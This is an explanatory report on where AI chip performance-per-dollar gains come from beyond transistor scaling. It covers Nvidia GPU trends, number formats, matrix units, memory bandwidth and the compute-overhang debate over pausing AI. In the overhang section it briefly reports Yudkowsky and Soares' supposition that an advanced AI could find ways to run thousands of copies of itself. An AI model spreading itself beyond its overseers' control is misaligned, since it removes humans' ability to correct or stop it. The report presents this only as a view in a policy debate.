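# Sources of AI accelerator performance gains beyond transistor scaling

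## What an AI chip does and how its performance per dollar is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which developed from chips for video game graphics, and Google's TPUs, which Google designed for neural networks from the start. A dollar spent on accelerators buys far more computation than it did ten years ago. Part of the gain comes from smaller transistors. The rest comes from circuits better suited to the arithmetic, number formats that use fewer bits, faster memory and links, and software that uses more of the chip's capacity. People working on AI policy now debate how much of this engineering work depends on AI customers.

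### The arithmetic

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. To produce each output number, a layer multiplies each input by a weight (a value set during training) and adds up the products. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, and a chip running it does one multiplication and one addition for each. The whole calculation is a vector times a matrix. Chips usually process many of these lists together, in a batch, which makes it one matrix times another. Convolutions, the layers long used for images, reduce to the same operation, as NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains. The steps in between, such as setting negative numbers to zero, add little arithmetic. *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the Google DeepMind book *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep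 learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications", which is accurate enough for chip design.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them done per second. By convention, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. A chip's peak speed is its number of processor blocks times its clock speed times the FLOPs each block does per clock tick. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has 108 blocks running at 1.41 GHz, and each block does 1,024 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers per tick, or 2,048 FLOPs. This gives a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 312 TFLOP/s. Smaller transistors help a designer fit more blocks on the chip and sometimes raise the clock speed. The number of multiply-adds per block per tick depends heavily on how the designer arranges the transistors and on the number format, meaning how the chip stores a number in bits. In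 a longer format called TF32, the A100 peaks at half the speed.

### Waiting for memory

Programs rarely reach a chip's peak performance, most often because the processor has to wait for data from memory. The weights of a large model do not fit on the processor, so they are stored in memory chips beside it and the processor has to fetch them. Whether fetching or arithmetic takes longer depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves.

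The layer above could run on Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip, with each number stored in two bytes. The V100 peaks at 125 TFLOP/s and moves about 900 billion bytes per second to and from memory.

| | One input | Batch of 512 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8.4 million | 4.3 billion |
| Bytes moved | 8.4 million | 13.6 million |
| Operations per byte | 1 | 315 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.07 microseconds | 34 microseconds |
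| Time to move the data | 9.3 microseconds | 15 microseconds |

With one input, the arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. With 512, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it 512 times, so it does 512 times the work in less than four times as long. The crossover comes at 125 trillion divided by 900 billion, about 139 operations per byte. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, has the term "machine balance" for this ratio and puts the whole rule in one line:

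attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Austin and colleagues show that, for large matrices of 16-bit numbers, the intensity is roughly the batch size. Multiplying B inputs by a D-by-F weight matrix takes 2BDF operations and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes, a ratio of about B when B is much smaller than D and F. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a machine balance near 300. The 512-input layer that easily kept the V100 busy is barely large enough to keep an H100 busy, because peak arithmetic grew about eightfold between the two chips while memory bandwidth grew less than fourfold. A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a server has to pool tokens from several hundred conversations to run these multiplications near the H100's peak.

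Chips also fall short of their peak speed when a job is too small to occupy them. NVIDIA gives the example of a single thread that reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations on them, which has a very high arithmetic intensity but leaves nearly all of the chip idle. Vendors also quote peaks that rest on favorable assumptions. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but that assumes the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero, and the ordinary figure is half as large. Even on large multiplications that suit the hardware, Austin and colleagues put the H100 and its successor, the B200, at 80 to 85 percent of the claimed peak, and TPUs closer to 95 percent.

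A program's utilization is the share of the chip's peak performance that it achieves. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a tutorial on kernels (the small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator), uses the example of a kernel running at 330 TFLOP/s. That is more than an A100 can reach, but a B200 can do about 2,000 TFLOP/s, so about five-sixths of its capacity is unused. A better kernel could recover some of that capacity without new hardware.

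### Nodes, dies and packages

Chipmakers print circuits onto a silicon wafer and cut it into pieces called dies. A process node is a generation of the manufacturing technique, named after a size such as 28 nm or 4 nm. The names once matched a physical dimension on the chip but are now only labels.

The lithography machine that prints the pattern can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at a time. This is called the reticle limit, and Nvidia's largest AI dies have been just under it since the V100. To use more silicon than that, a designer has to join several dies in one package, the housing that connects silicon to the circuit board. A modern accelerator's package also holds its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor.

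Transistor scaling covers the gains from making transistors smaller, cheaper or more energy-efficient. A new node typically fits more transistors into each square millimetre and cuts the energy each one uses to switch. Transistor scaling does not cover getting more multiplications from the same number of transistors or supplying them with data faster. The boundary is a little blurry in practice, because designers often use the space that a new node frees to add circuits that would not have fit before.

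### Performance divided by price

Price-performance is a chip's computation per second in a stated number format, divided by its purchase price. The format must be stated because comparing an old chip's 32-bit speed with a new chip's 8-bit speed gives a much larger gain than comparing both chips in the same format. The larger gain is a fair measure only if buyers can use the 8-bit format. The purchase price excludes electricity, buildings and the network between chips.

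A chip's price is the unit cost of making it plus the vendor's markup. Suppose a chip does 1,000 TFLOP/s, costs $6,000 to make and sells for $30,000. Each dollar buys 33 billion FLOP/s. If competition forces the vendor to halve the price, each dollar buys 67 billion FLOP/s, even though the chip hasn't changed. In a shortage, a rising markup can cancel out a technical gain. The markup also funds the next design, so a price cut that looks like progress may slow the development of later chips.

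### The overhang argument

These distinctions matter in debates about pausing AI development. If governments stopped companies from training more powerful models for some years while chips kept improving, developers could afford far more computation when the pause ended than before it, and AI capabilities would jump. The backlog of unused computing power is called a compute overhang. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman used this idea to argue for developing advanced AI soon. He thought shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slow, manageable takeoff because less of an overhang would have built up.

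In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) thought that hardware research, which most pause proposals left out, would be politically much harder to stop because GPUs have so many other uses. If GPU price-performance kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, AI systems would be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year pause. Belrose doubted that lifting the pause gradually would fully solve this problem, because legally available hardware would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

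The assumption of steady growth remains common. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab whose computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. A lab that starts a year late can then repeat its original research schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan counts this as an advantage because the lab can put the spare capacity into safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds on the same premise. But Gan measures the total computing power of the chips a lab runs, which grows when the lab spends more as well as when chips get better. A pause could affect spending and chip improvement quite differently.

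The main reply is that chips do not improve by themselves. In the pseudonymous post *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, RobertM (2024) argued that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that pushes AI forward, including hardware research, chip production and new people entering the field. Many of these steps have to happen in sequence, so developers might need about as long to work through an overhang as they would have taken without the pause. A commenter called Logan objected that Nvidia also sells to gamers and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. This point about other buyers is harder to dismiss than Logan's further claim that three new generations of chips in three years would make computation 64 times cheaper. That figure was far too high, since Nvidia took more than two years to release the first of the three, and Belrose's trend gives a factor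 of about 2.3 over three years.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, object on other grounds. They expect intelligence to have thresholds, so even an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon find ways to run thousands of copies of itself. They also note that Altman warned of an overhang and then went on to build enormous amounts of computing hardware. Neither point is about whether chips would keep improving during a pause.

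### Looking for overhangs elsewhere

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production histories and a set of 21 case studies. Heninger looked for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a burst of growth back to the trend, driven by an input that had kept improving during the pause. None of the cases fit this pattern.

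The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when a car with a jet engine first took the record. Two years of very fast gains followed, but they fell short of the old trend and then stopped. The graph for optical fibre has the right shape, but the pause was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three simultaneous advances. Heninger could find no usable cost data for alcohol in the United States, which had looked promising because Prohibition ended after thirteen years of industrial progress. Americans also drank less after the ban than before it.

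The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because few of the technologies they cover ever went through a pause imposed from outside. A comment on the AI Impacts post adds that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while the bottleneck for AI may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed case is more useful as evidence about funding. Jet engines improved during the pause because air forces, and later airlines, wanted them, and record-breaking cars made up effectively none of the market. AI chips are nearly the opposite case. Heninger noted in 2023 that AI was already a major market for GPUs and the only one for TPUs. By 2026, Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* expected AI data-centre chips to bring in up to roughly half of the chip industry's revenue.

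### Flat demand and collapsed demand

If AI demand stops growing but doesn't fall, buyers keep spending about the same sum every year. Chip companies keep the revenue that pays for new designs, and the stock of chips still grows as long as buyers add chips faster than they retire them. Progress might still slow, because a flat budget pays for less development if each generation costs more to develop than the last.

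If demand collapses, orders drop to a small fraction of their previous level. Prices probably fall as vendors clear their stock, so performance per dollar could jump just as the money for the next generation disappears. Kumar (2025), an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *AI helped save the chip industry* that advanced chipmaking could then become unsustainable, because manufacturing keeps getting more expensive, customers outside AI do not want to pay more, and the special features of AI processors have few other uses. Kumar saw signs in mid-2025 that AI was stalling. It did not stall, but the argument about a collapse does not depend on that forecast.

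A pause in training need not cause chip spending to collapse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by moving computing power from research to other uses. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make models more capable from 64 percent to 19 percent and raises the share serving customers from 19 percent to 51 percent, so it still needs its chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so there seem to be plenty of customers to serve. Under such a pause, chip spending might level off or keep rising. A financial bust, or a ban on using AI as well as developing it, would come much closer to Kumar's case.

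What either scenario would do to a particular source of gain, such as a new kind of memory, depends on the answers to four questions:

1. How much did it add, apart from transistor scaling and changes in markup?
2. Who paid for the work? Some of it was AI-targeted design work, meaning engineering done mainly because AI buyers would pay for the result. Some came out of budgets for games, phones or supercomputers.
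3. Who else would buy it? The introduction to *How to Scale Your Model* points out how costly a bet the TPU would have been had neural networks not taken off, since it is less flexible than a GPU.
4. How much room is left? A number format cannot go below one bit, for instance. Where a technique has nearly run its course, the gains would end soon even with AI spending at its height, and losing the AI buyers would cost little.

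## Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and the division of a 5,000-fold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made the best-known attempt to separate transistor scaling from other sources of progress. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, presented at the Hot Chips conference, Dally (2023) compared Nvidia GPUs by their peak speed at inference (running a trained model). The K20X of 2012 peaked at 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 of 2022 at 4,000 trillion, a gain of about 1,000-fold in ten years. Dally split the gain into four factors: shorter number formats, newer process nodes, sparsity (skipping zeros), and complex instructions (single commands that set off many multiplications at once). Matrix units carry out the most important of these instructions.

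A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200, which peaks at 20,000 trillion operations per second, bringing the gain to 5,000-fold over twelve years. The B200 also added a fifth factor, because it contains two dies, each close to the reticle limit. Dally gave much the same account in a May 2026 talk at the National University of Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026).

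| Source of gain | Factor, 2023 | Share | Factor, 2024 and 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | about 13 | 30% |
| Process node | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Second die | none | none | 2 | 8% |
| Whole gain | 1,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 100% |

In Singapore, Dally gave no number for complex instructions, but dividing 5,000 by the other factors leaves 13, close to the 12.5 in the 2024 slides. Dally has some incentive to credit design over manufacturing, because Nvidia designs these chips and TSMC manufactures them, but the factors are specific enough to check.

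### Why the shares use logarithms

The factors multiply, so there is no obvious way to divide the 5,000-fold gain among them. The amount each factor adds depends on the order in which they are applied, and nothing about the chips makes one order more correct than another. If the threefold process gain comes first, it raises performance from 1 to 3, adding 2 units. If it comes last, it raises performance from 1,667 to 5,000, adding 3,333 units, or two-thirds of the total.

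Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor gets the same share whatever the order:

share of a factor = log(factor) ÷ log(whole gain)

On a logarithmic scale, process accounts for log 3 ÷ log 5,000, or 0.477 ÷ 3.699, which is 13 percent of the gain. Equivalently, the process node supplied 1.6 of the 12.3 doublings in a 5,000-fold gain. Without it, the gain would have been about 1,700-fold, so the contribution is larger than Dally's description of it as 3x out of the 5,000x makes it sound.

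Performance rose fivefold from the H100 to the B200, but the sources of that gain were quite different from those over the whole period. Halving the number of bits doubled performance, the second die doubled it again, and the new process contributed a factor of about 1.2. Matrix units and sparsity added almost nothing. Because the second die adds to the manufacturing cost, it improves performance per dollar much less than performance per chip.

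### Where the extra power and silicon went

Dally measured the process factor by performance per watt. The node names, 28 nm and 4 nm, suggest a sevenfold improvement, but he put it at threefold and pointed out that the spacing of the metal wires had shrunk by slightly less than that. NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes him on "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself".

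Performance per watt is a reasonable measure of the gain from process when heat limits a chip's speed, since extra transistors are of little use if the chip cannot power them. Transistor density is another. If wires and transistors shrink almost threefold in both directions, nearly nine times as many fit in the same area. Crediting process with a factor of nine would raise its share to about 26 percent and lower the shares for design. Designers needed the extra room for matrix units, so some of the gain Dally credits to complex instructions also depended on smaller transistors.

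Dally's 2024 slides give a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X. The second die explains one doubling, because twice the silicon needs roughly twice the power, but the accounts don't list the other doubling separately. Dally explained formats, instructions and sparsity as ways to save energy. Together with process, they multiply to about 2,400, nearly twice the efficiency gain on the same slides. If these factors all measure energy, at least one must be too large. Nvidia's dies also grew before they reached the reticle limit, and neither account lists that growth.

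### Why 32 bits to 4 bits gives eightfold, not 32-fold

The most likely candidate is the factor for number formats. Dally reasons from the multiplier circuit, which combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 gives a gain of 4 × 4, the factor of 16 in the 2023 account. In Singapore, Dally described the step from 8 bits to 4 as almost another fourfold gain. That would bring the total to nearly 64, but his figure is 32, which counts the last step only as a doubling.

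The B200's specifications also show a doubling, from 10,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers to 20,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The earlier A100 follows the same pattern. In slides hosted by ACM, Dally listed it at 156 trillion operations per second in TF32, 312 trillion in 16-bit formats, 624 trillion with 8-bit integers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit integers. Three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, would therefore raise peak speed about eightfold.

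Speed rises less than the multiplier's energy falls because a chip also has to move and add numbers. Moving a number takes energy in proportion to its bits, as Dally noted, and a wire that carries one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit numbers but not four. The additions also shrink less than the multiplications. The first matrix units, for example, multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the products in 32 bits. So a multiplier a quarter of the size usually only doubles the speed, and the designer can use the remaining savings for more circuits or lower power.

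A table of chip speeds from the research group Epoch AI makes it possible to divide the gain by speed alone. The table lists the GB200, a version of the B200 that Nvidia sells with its own general-purpose processor. The last two rows below follow from the B200's peak and the doubling that sparsity provides.

| Chip and kind of arithmetic | Peak, in TFLOP/s | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
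| K20X, ordinary 32-bit circuits | 3.9 | |
| GB200, ordinary 32-bit circuits | 90 | 23 |
| GB200, matrix units, 16-bit | 2,500 | 28 |
| GB200, matrix units, 4-bit | 10,000 | 4 |
| GB200, matrix units, 4-bit with sparsity | 20,000 | 2 |

The factor of 28 combines the gain from matrix units with the gain from halving the bits. The P100, which had no matrix units, ran 16-bit arithmetic at twice its 32-bit speed, so the format accounts for a factor of two and the matrix units for about 14, close to Dally's 12.5. Number formats therefore contribute a factor of 2 × 4, or eight, which is 24 percent of the logarithm of the total gain instead of 41 percent. The missing factor of four is in the first step, the 23-fold growth in ordinary 32-bit speed. Dally's factors for process and the second die explain only sixfold of that growth.

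By this method, better transistors, more silicon, more power and general design improvements supplied about 37 percent of the gain. Customers who use GPUs for graphics or scientific simulation can also benefit from that part, because it doesn't require matrix units or short formats. The figure is approximate. Epoch lists the B200 on its own at only 62 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, and using that value would cut the first factor to 16 and raise the matrix-unit factor to about 18.

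### The trend across 102 GPUs

Dally's chart shows one chip per generation and changes number formats across generations. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) analyses each format separately. The researchers, based at MIT, collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time, and the line's slope gives a constant yearly growth rate. They used the speed of a chip's matrix units wherever it had them and counted a package with two dies as one GPU.

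| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |

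These speeds exclude sparsity, which would add roughly ten percentage points a year to the 16-bit and 32-bit growth rates. Release prices and rated power rose faster at the top of the range, by 23 percent and 9 percent a year respectively for the best GPU of each year. The prices are the weakest part of the data, because Nvidia rarely publishes them for its most expensive chips and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar results and did not adjust prices for inflation.

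Their trends allow a rough estimate of the gain per dollar. From the K20X to the GB200, 16-bit speed without sparsity rose about 630-fold. If the price of Nvidia's best GPU grew by 23 percent a year, it rose about twelvefold over the same twelve years, which leaves a gain of a little over 50-fold per dollar. The trend for all the GPUs, a 41 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar, gives about 60-fold. For someone who kept using 16-bit numbers, the gain per dollar was therefore about one-hundredth of the 5,000-fold gain.

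A program limited mainly by memory bandwidth, such as a language model writing a reply for a single user, gained less than the peak speeds suggest, even per chip. The memory bandwidth of the best GPUs grew by about 30 percent a year, or 22-fold in twelve years. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 32 lets the same bandwidth carry up to eight times as many weights. Together, these give a gain of at most about 180-fold.

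### The objection to mixing formats

Nvidia promotes its long-run gains as "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, credits the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with the name. In a 2024 version, Huang compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, with the B200, at 20,000 TFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. The gain was 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138 percent a year. Across all data-centre GPUs, the fastest trend Del Sozzo and colleagues found was 73 percent a year, for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity.

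They consider mixing number formats questionable when measuring past gains and plainly wrong when forecasting, since the number of bits cannot keep falling. The objection to forecasts is hard to dispute, because 4 bits can be halved at most twice more, even if a one-bit format proved useful. The case against counting past gains this way is weaker, since a company that runs its models in 4 bits without losing accuracy gets the extra speed and has no reason to ignore it.

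Keeping the format fixed at 16 bits removes only some of the one-time gains from the trend. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their 32-bit speeds. That fairly reflects what the chips could do, but it means the trend includes the halving from 32 bits to 16. It also includes the arrival of matrix units in 2017. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten.

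In Epoch's table, 16-bit speed grows more slowly, by 36 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Epoch's wider range of hardware, which gives weight to chips that few AI developers use, and partly to Epoch treating matrix units separately. They argue that matrix units belong in the same series as ordinary circuits because both take up limited space on the die. This seems right for AI buyers, since nobody would train a large model on the ordinary circuits of a chip that has matrix units.

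### What the average dollar buys

Even a careful trend across 102 GPUs gives a chip that sold poorly as much weight as the H100. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI weighted chips by what buyers spent on them. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it estimated sales and prices for 24 accelerators, including Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's, and calculated:

performance per dollar = total performance of the chips sold ÷ total spending on them

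Epoch measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is the peak number of operations per second times the number of bits in the format. A chip that does 1,000 TFLOP/s in 16 bits and 2,000 TFLOP/s in 8 bits scores 16,000 either way. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, which leaves the score unchanged.

By this measure, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025. Epoch's fitted trend is growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling about every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent a year. Growth calculated from the first and last quarters alone is closer to 40 percent a year.

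Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, because most of the spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200, whose prices barely changed. Then Nvidia began shipping the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. By the last quarter of 2025, those two chips accounted for almost 80 percent of the spending that Epoch tracked. The GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

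Some of the growth came from lower prices rather than better chips. Epoch estimates that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the same chip offered about 25 percent more performance per dollar. The average also depends on which companies' markups the prices include. Epoch prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which makes TPUs look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

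A three-year series with one big generational change could easily give a misleading trend, so a longer comparison is useful. Epoch finds that the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or about 47 percent a year over nine years, which is very close to the shorter trend.

Bit-operations are not a completely neutral way to compare formats, however. In Epoch's table of chip speeds, the newest Blackwell chips are only about 120 times as fast as the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic. That is a 22-fold gain per dollar, or about 39 percent a year, much like the MIT estimate. The gap between the 16-bit and bit-operation figures probably comes from the 4-bit circuits in the newest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, which is the same GPU sold without Nvidia's processor, runs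 about three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, instead of the usual twice.

### Choosing a growth rate

The choice of trend greatly affects the overhang argument. Belrose's 16-fold gain over a ten-year pause matches the MIT trend for 32-bit speed per dollar. The MIT trend for 16-bit speed per dollar gives about 31-fold and Epoch's gives about 54-fold. Dally's figures, which double about once a year, would give around 1,000-fold. They can't be used to estimate an overhang, because they don't account for prices and sustaining that rate would require number formats to keep shrinking as they did from 32 bits to 4.

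Epoch's series is the best of these for estimating how much computing power the industry's current spending buys, because it tracks the chips that companies buy. The MIT trends suit users who must stay with one number format, and their figure for memory bandwidth per dollar is a warning for anyone whose programs spend most of their time waiting for data. Dally's accounts are the most detailed guide to which engineering changes made a single chip faster, provided the reader lowers the factor for number formats to about eight and accounts for the extra power and silicon.

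These rates may not continue. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rate they measured will, because shorter formats and extra dies may soon bring diminishing returns. Dally was more optimistic in 2024, when he expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve hardware efficiency another tenfold. That is a little over three doublings, compared with about ten in the previous twelve years.

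## Graphics chips before deep learning

Until 2016, Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware aimed at neural networks. The company sold them mainly to gamers, with scientific computing as a smaller market. The decade from 2006 to 2016 therefore gives a rough baseline for how fast price-performance improves without AI buyers.

Early graphics chips had separate circuits for separate drawing steps, such as positioning the corners of shapes and coloring pixels. In 2006 Nvidia replaced them with many identical cores that could do either job and, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, general arithmetic. In 2008 Nvidia added circuits for 64-bit numbers, which many scientific programs need. Budgets were small by current standards. Nvidia's annual revenue grew from under $1 billion in 2000 to between $3 billion and $4 billion in 2010, according to the hardware review site TechSpot.

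### What a dollar bought

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two databases into a list of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Their price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Belrose's overhang estimate uses essentially this rate. The data run past 2016 but leave out matrix units and short number formats, so even the later years mostly reflect circuits that games use.

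Epoch also looked at 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine learning models. Their price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch doubted that they were improving faster than GPUs in general. The confidence interval, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the general trend. The older GPUs in this group were also average value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best, so AI labs may have started buying better-value chips.

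Earlier estimates showed slower improvement. In 2017, AI Impacts found that the lowest price of 32-bit arithmetic was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, and it estimated about 12 years using scores on the Passmark graphics benchmark. The price of computing in general had fallen tenfold every four years over the previous quarter century, although the measures differed somewhat. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) repeated the analysis with both launch prices and online retail prices.

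| Estimate, 32-bit arithmetic | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.1 years | 40% |
| Epoch AI, best value each month | 2006–2021 | 3.0 years | 26% |
| AI Impacts, best value at launch prices | 2007–2020 | 3.8 years | 20% |
| AI Impacts, best value at shop prices | 2011–2020 | 5.1 years | 15% |

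The last three rows have the most similar methods, because they all track the best price for performance available at the time. Part of the remaining gap may come from the end dates. When AI Impacts stopped collecting data in January 2020, no new card had beaten the best launch price of 2017, about three cents per billion FLOP/s. The group offered a $20 bounty for a better one, which nobody claimed. Cryptocurrency miners pushed up shop prices in 2017, but this hardly affected the trend, since the years 2011 to 2016 alone give almost the same rate.

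AI Impacts found much faster progress for 16-bit multiply-adds, about tenfold in five years. It suspected that some of this improvement was a one-time effect of designers giving the 16-bit format more space on the chip.

### Separating design from transistors

None of these trends shows how much of the progress came from better chip design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, proposed a measure for this, which they called the chip specialization return:

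chip specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors alone

A model built from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs estimates the expected gain. It uses a chip's process node, die size, clock speed and power limit to predict how the chip's speed should compare with an older chip's if the designers of both used their transistors equally well. In the model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm has about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45 nm chip, but only about 300 times if it has to stay under 800 watts. "Transistors alone" therefore includes gains from larger dies and higher power as well as from transistor scaling.

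For games, the return was close to 1. Fuchs and Wentzlaff plotted five results from popular games, each tested on more than 20 GPUs, and found that frame rates rose about four to six times between 2011 and 2017. The return on speed was between 0.95 and 1.44. In *Crysis 3*, for example, cards became 4.15 times faster, compared with the model's prediction of about 4.4 times, so designers got slightly less from each transistor than before. The return on energy efficiency was similar, at 0.99 to 1.47. Over a longer period, Nvidia's 16 nm chips had roughly the same return as its 65 nm chips from several generations earlier.

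Bitcoin mining chips improved far more than graphics chips, but also mostly because of better transistors. Their speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold between 2012 and 2016. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and design for the remaining factor of 1.7. The big design gain had come earlier, when miners switched from general-purpose processors to chips built only for mining. Counting that switch, speed per square millimetre rose about 600,000-fold.

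In a post for SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the ACM, Fuchs and Wentzlaff explained that there are only so many ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a chip, and designers can use each improvement only once. Neural networks were still new enough for design to help. On FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture, the return for two image-recognition networks rose up to sixfold in about four years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off too as the field matured.

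### The predicted wall

They also forecast how much further each kind of chip could improve, assuming transistor scaling would end at 5 nm. Gaming GPUs would become only 1.4 to 2.5 times faster within a power limit of 345 watts. FPGAs running neural networks would become 2.1 to 3.4 times faster.

The forecast for games was fairly good. Multiplying the gains that TechSpot measured for each generation gives an increase of about four times from the GTX 1080 Ti of 2017, which belongs to the newest generation in the paper, to the RTX 5090 of 2025. But the RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, and scaling its speed down in proportion to the power limit reduces the increase to about 2.4 times, just inside the predicted range. The true figure is probably a little above the range, because lowering a chip's power limit usually reduces its speed by a smaller proportion than its power.

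AI chips improved far more than anything in the forecast. Nvidia's GB200 is 20 times as fast as the V100 of 2017 in 16-bit arithmetic, and 80 times as fast if the newer chip uses 4-bit numbers. It is made on a process close to the one Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed would be the last. The comparison isn't a strict test of their forecast, because they made none for neural networks on GPUs, and the GB200 has two dies and a much larger power supply. They had also warned that a field with four years of data was hard to predict.

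Applying their measure roughly to the 5,000-fold gain from the K20X to the B200 gives a return of about 220, if the 23-fold rise in ordinary 32-bit speed represents the transistors' contribution. The return for the games was at most 1.5. The comparison overstates the AI chips' advantage because it uses peak speeds instead of measured ones, but the difference is still enormous. The difference fits the paper's argument better than its forecast, because most of it comes from matrix units and shorter number formats, which are largely one-time gains.

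Transistor scaling did not end at 5 nm, but it has become expensive. In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modelled the eight process nodes after 3 nm. They estimated that achieving gains similar to past ones with the current design approach would increase chip area at least 78-fold and manufacturing cost at least 117-fold.

### Gaming cards since 2016

On paper, gaming cards kept improving quickly. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch's data to track 32-bit speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* plots the best-value GPUs in the same series, whose performance rose from about 0.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, or about 39 percent a year. Growth was steepest after 2017.

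Games did not speed up nearly as much. TechSpot compared Nvidia cards that cost about $500 at launch:

| Period | Cards compared | Gain in game performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | GTX 580 to GTX 980 | 140% |
| 2015–2020 | GTX 980 to RTX 3070 | slightly more than 140% |
| 2020–2025 | RTX 3070 to RTX 5070 | 50% |

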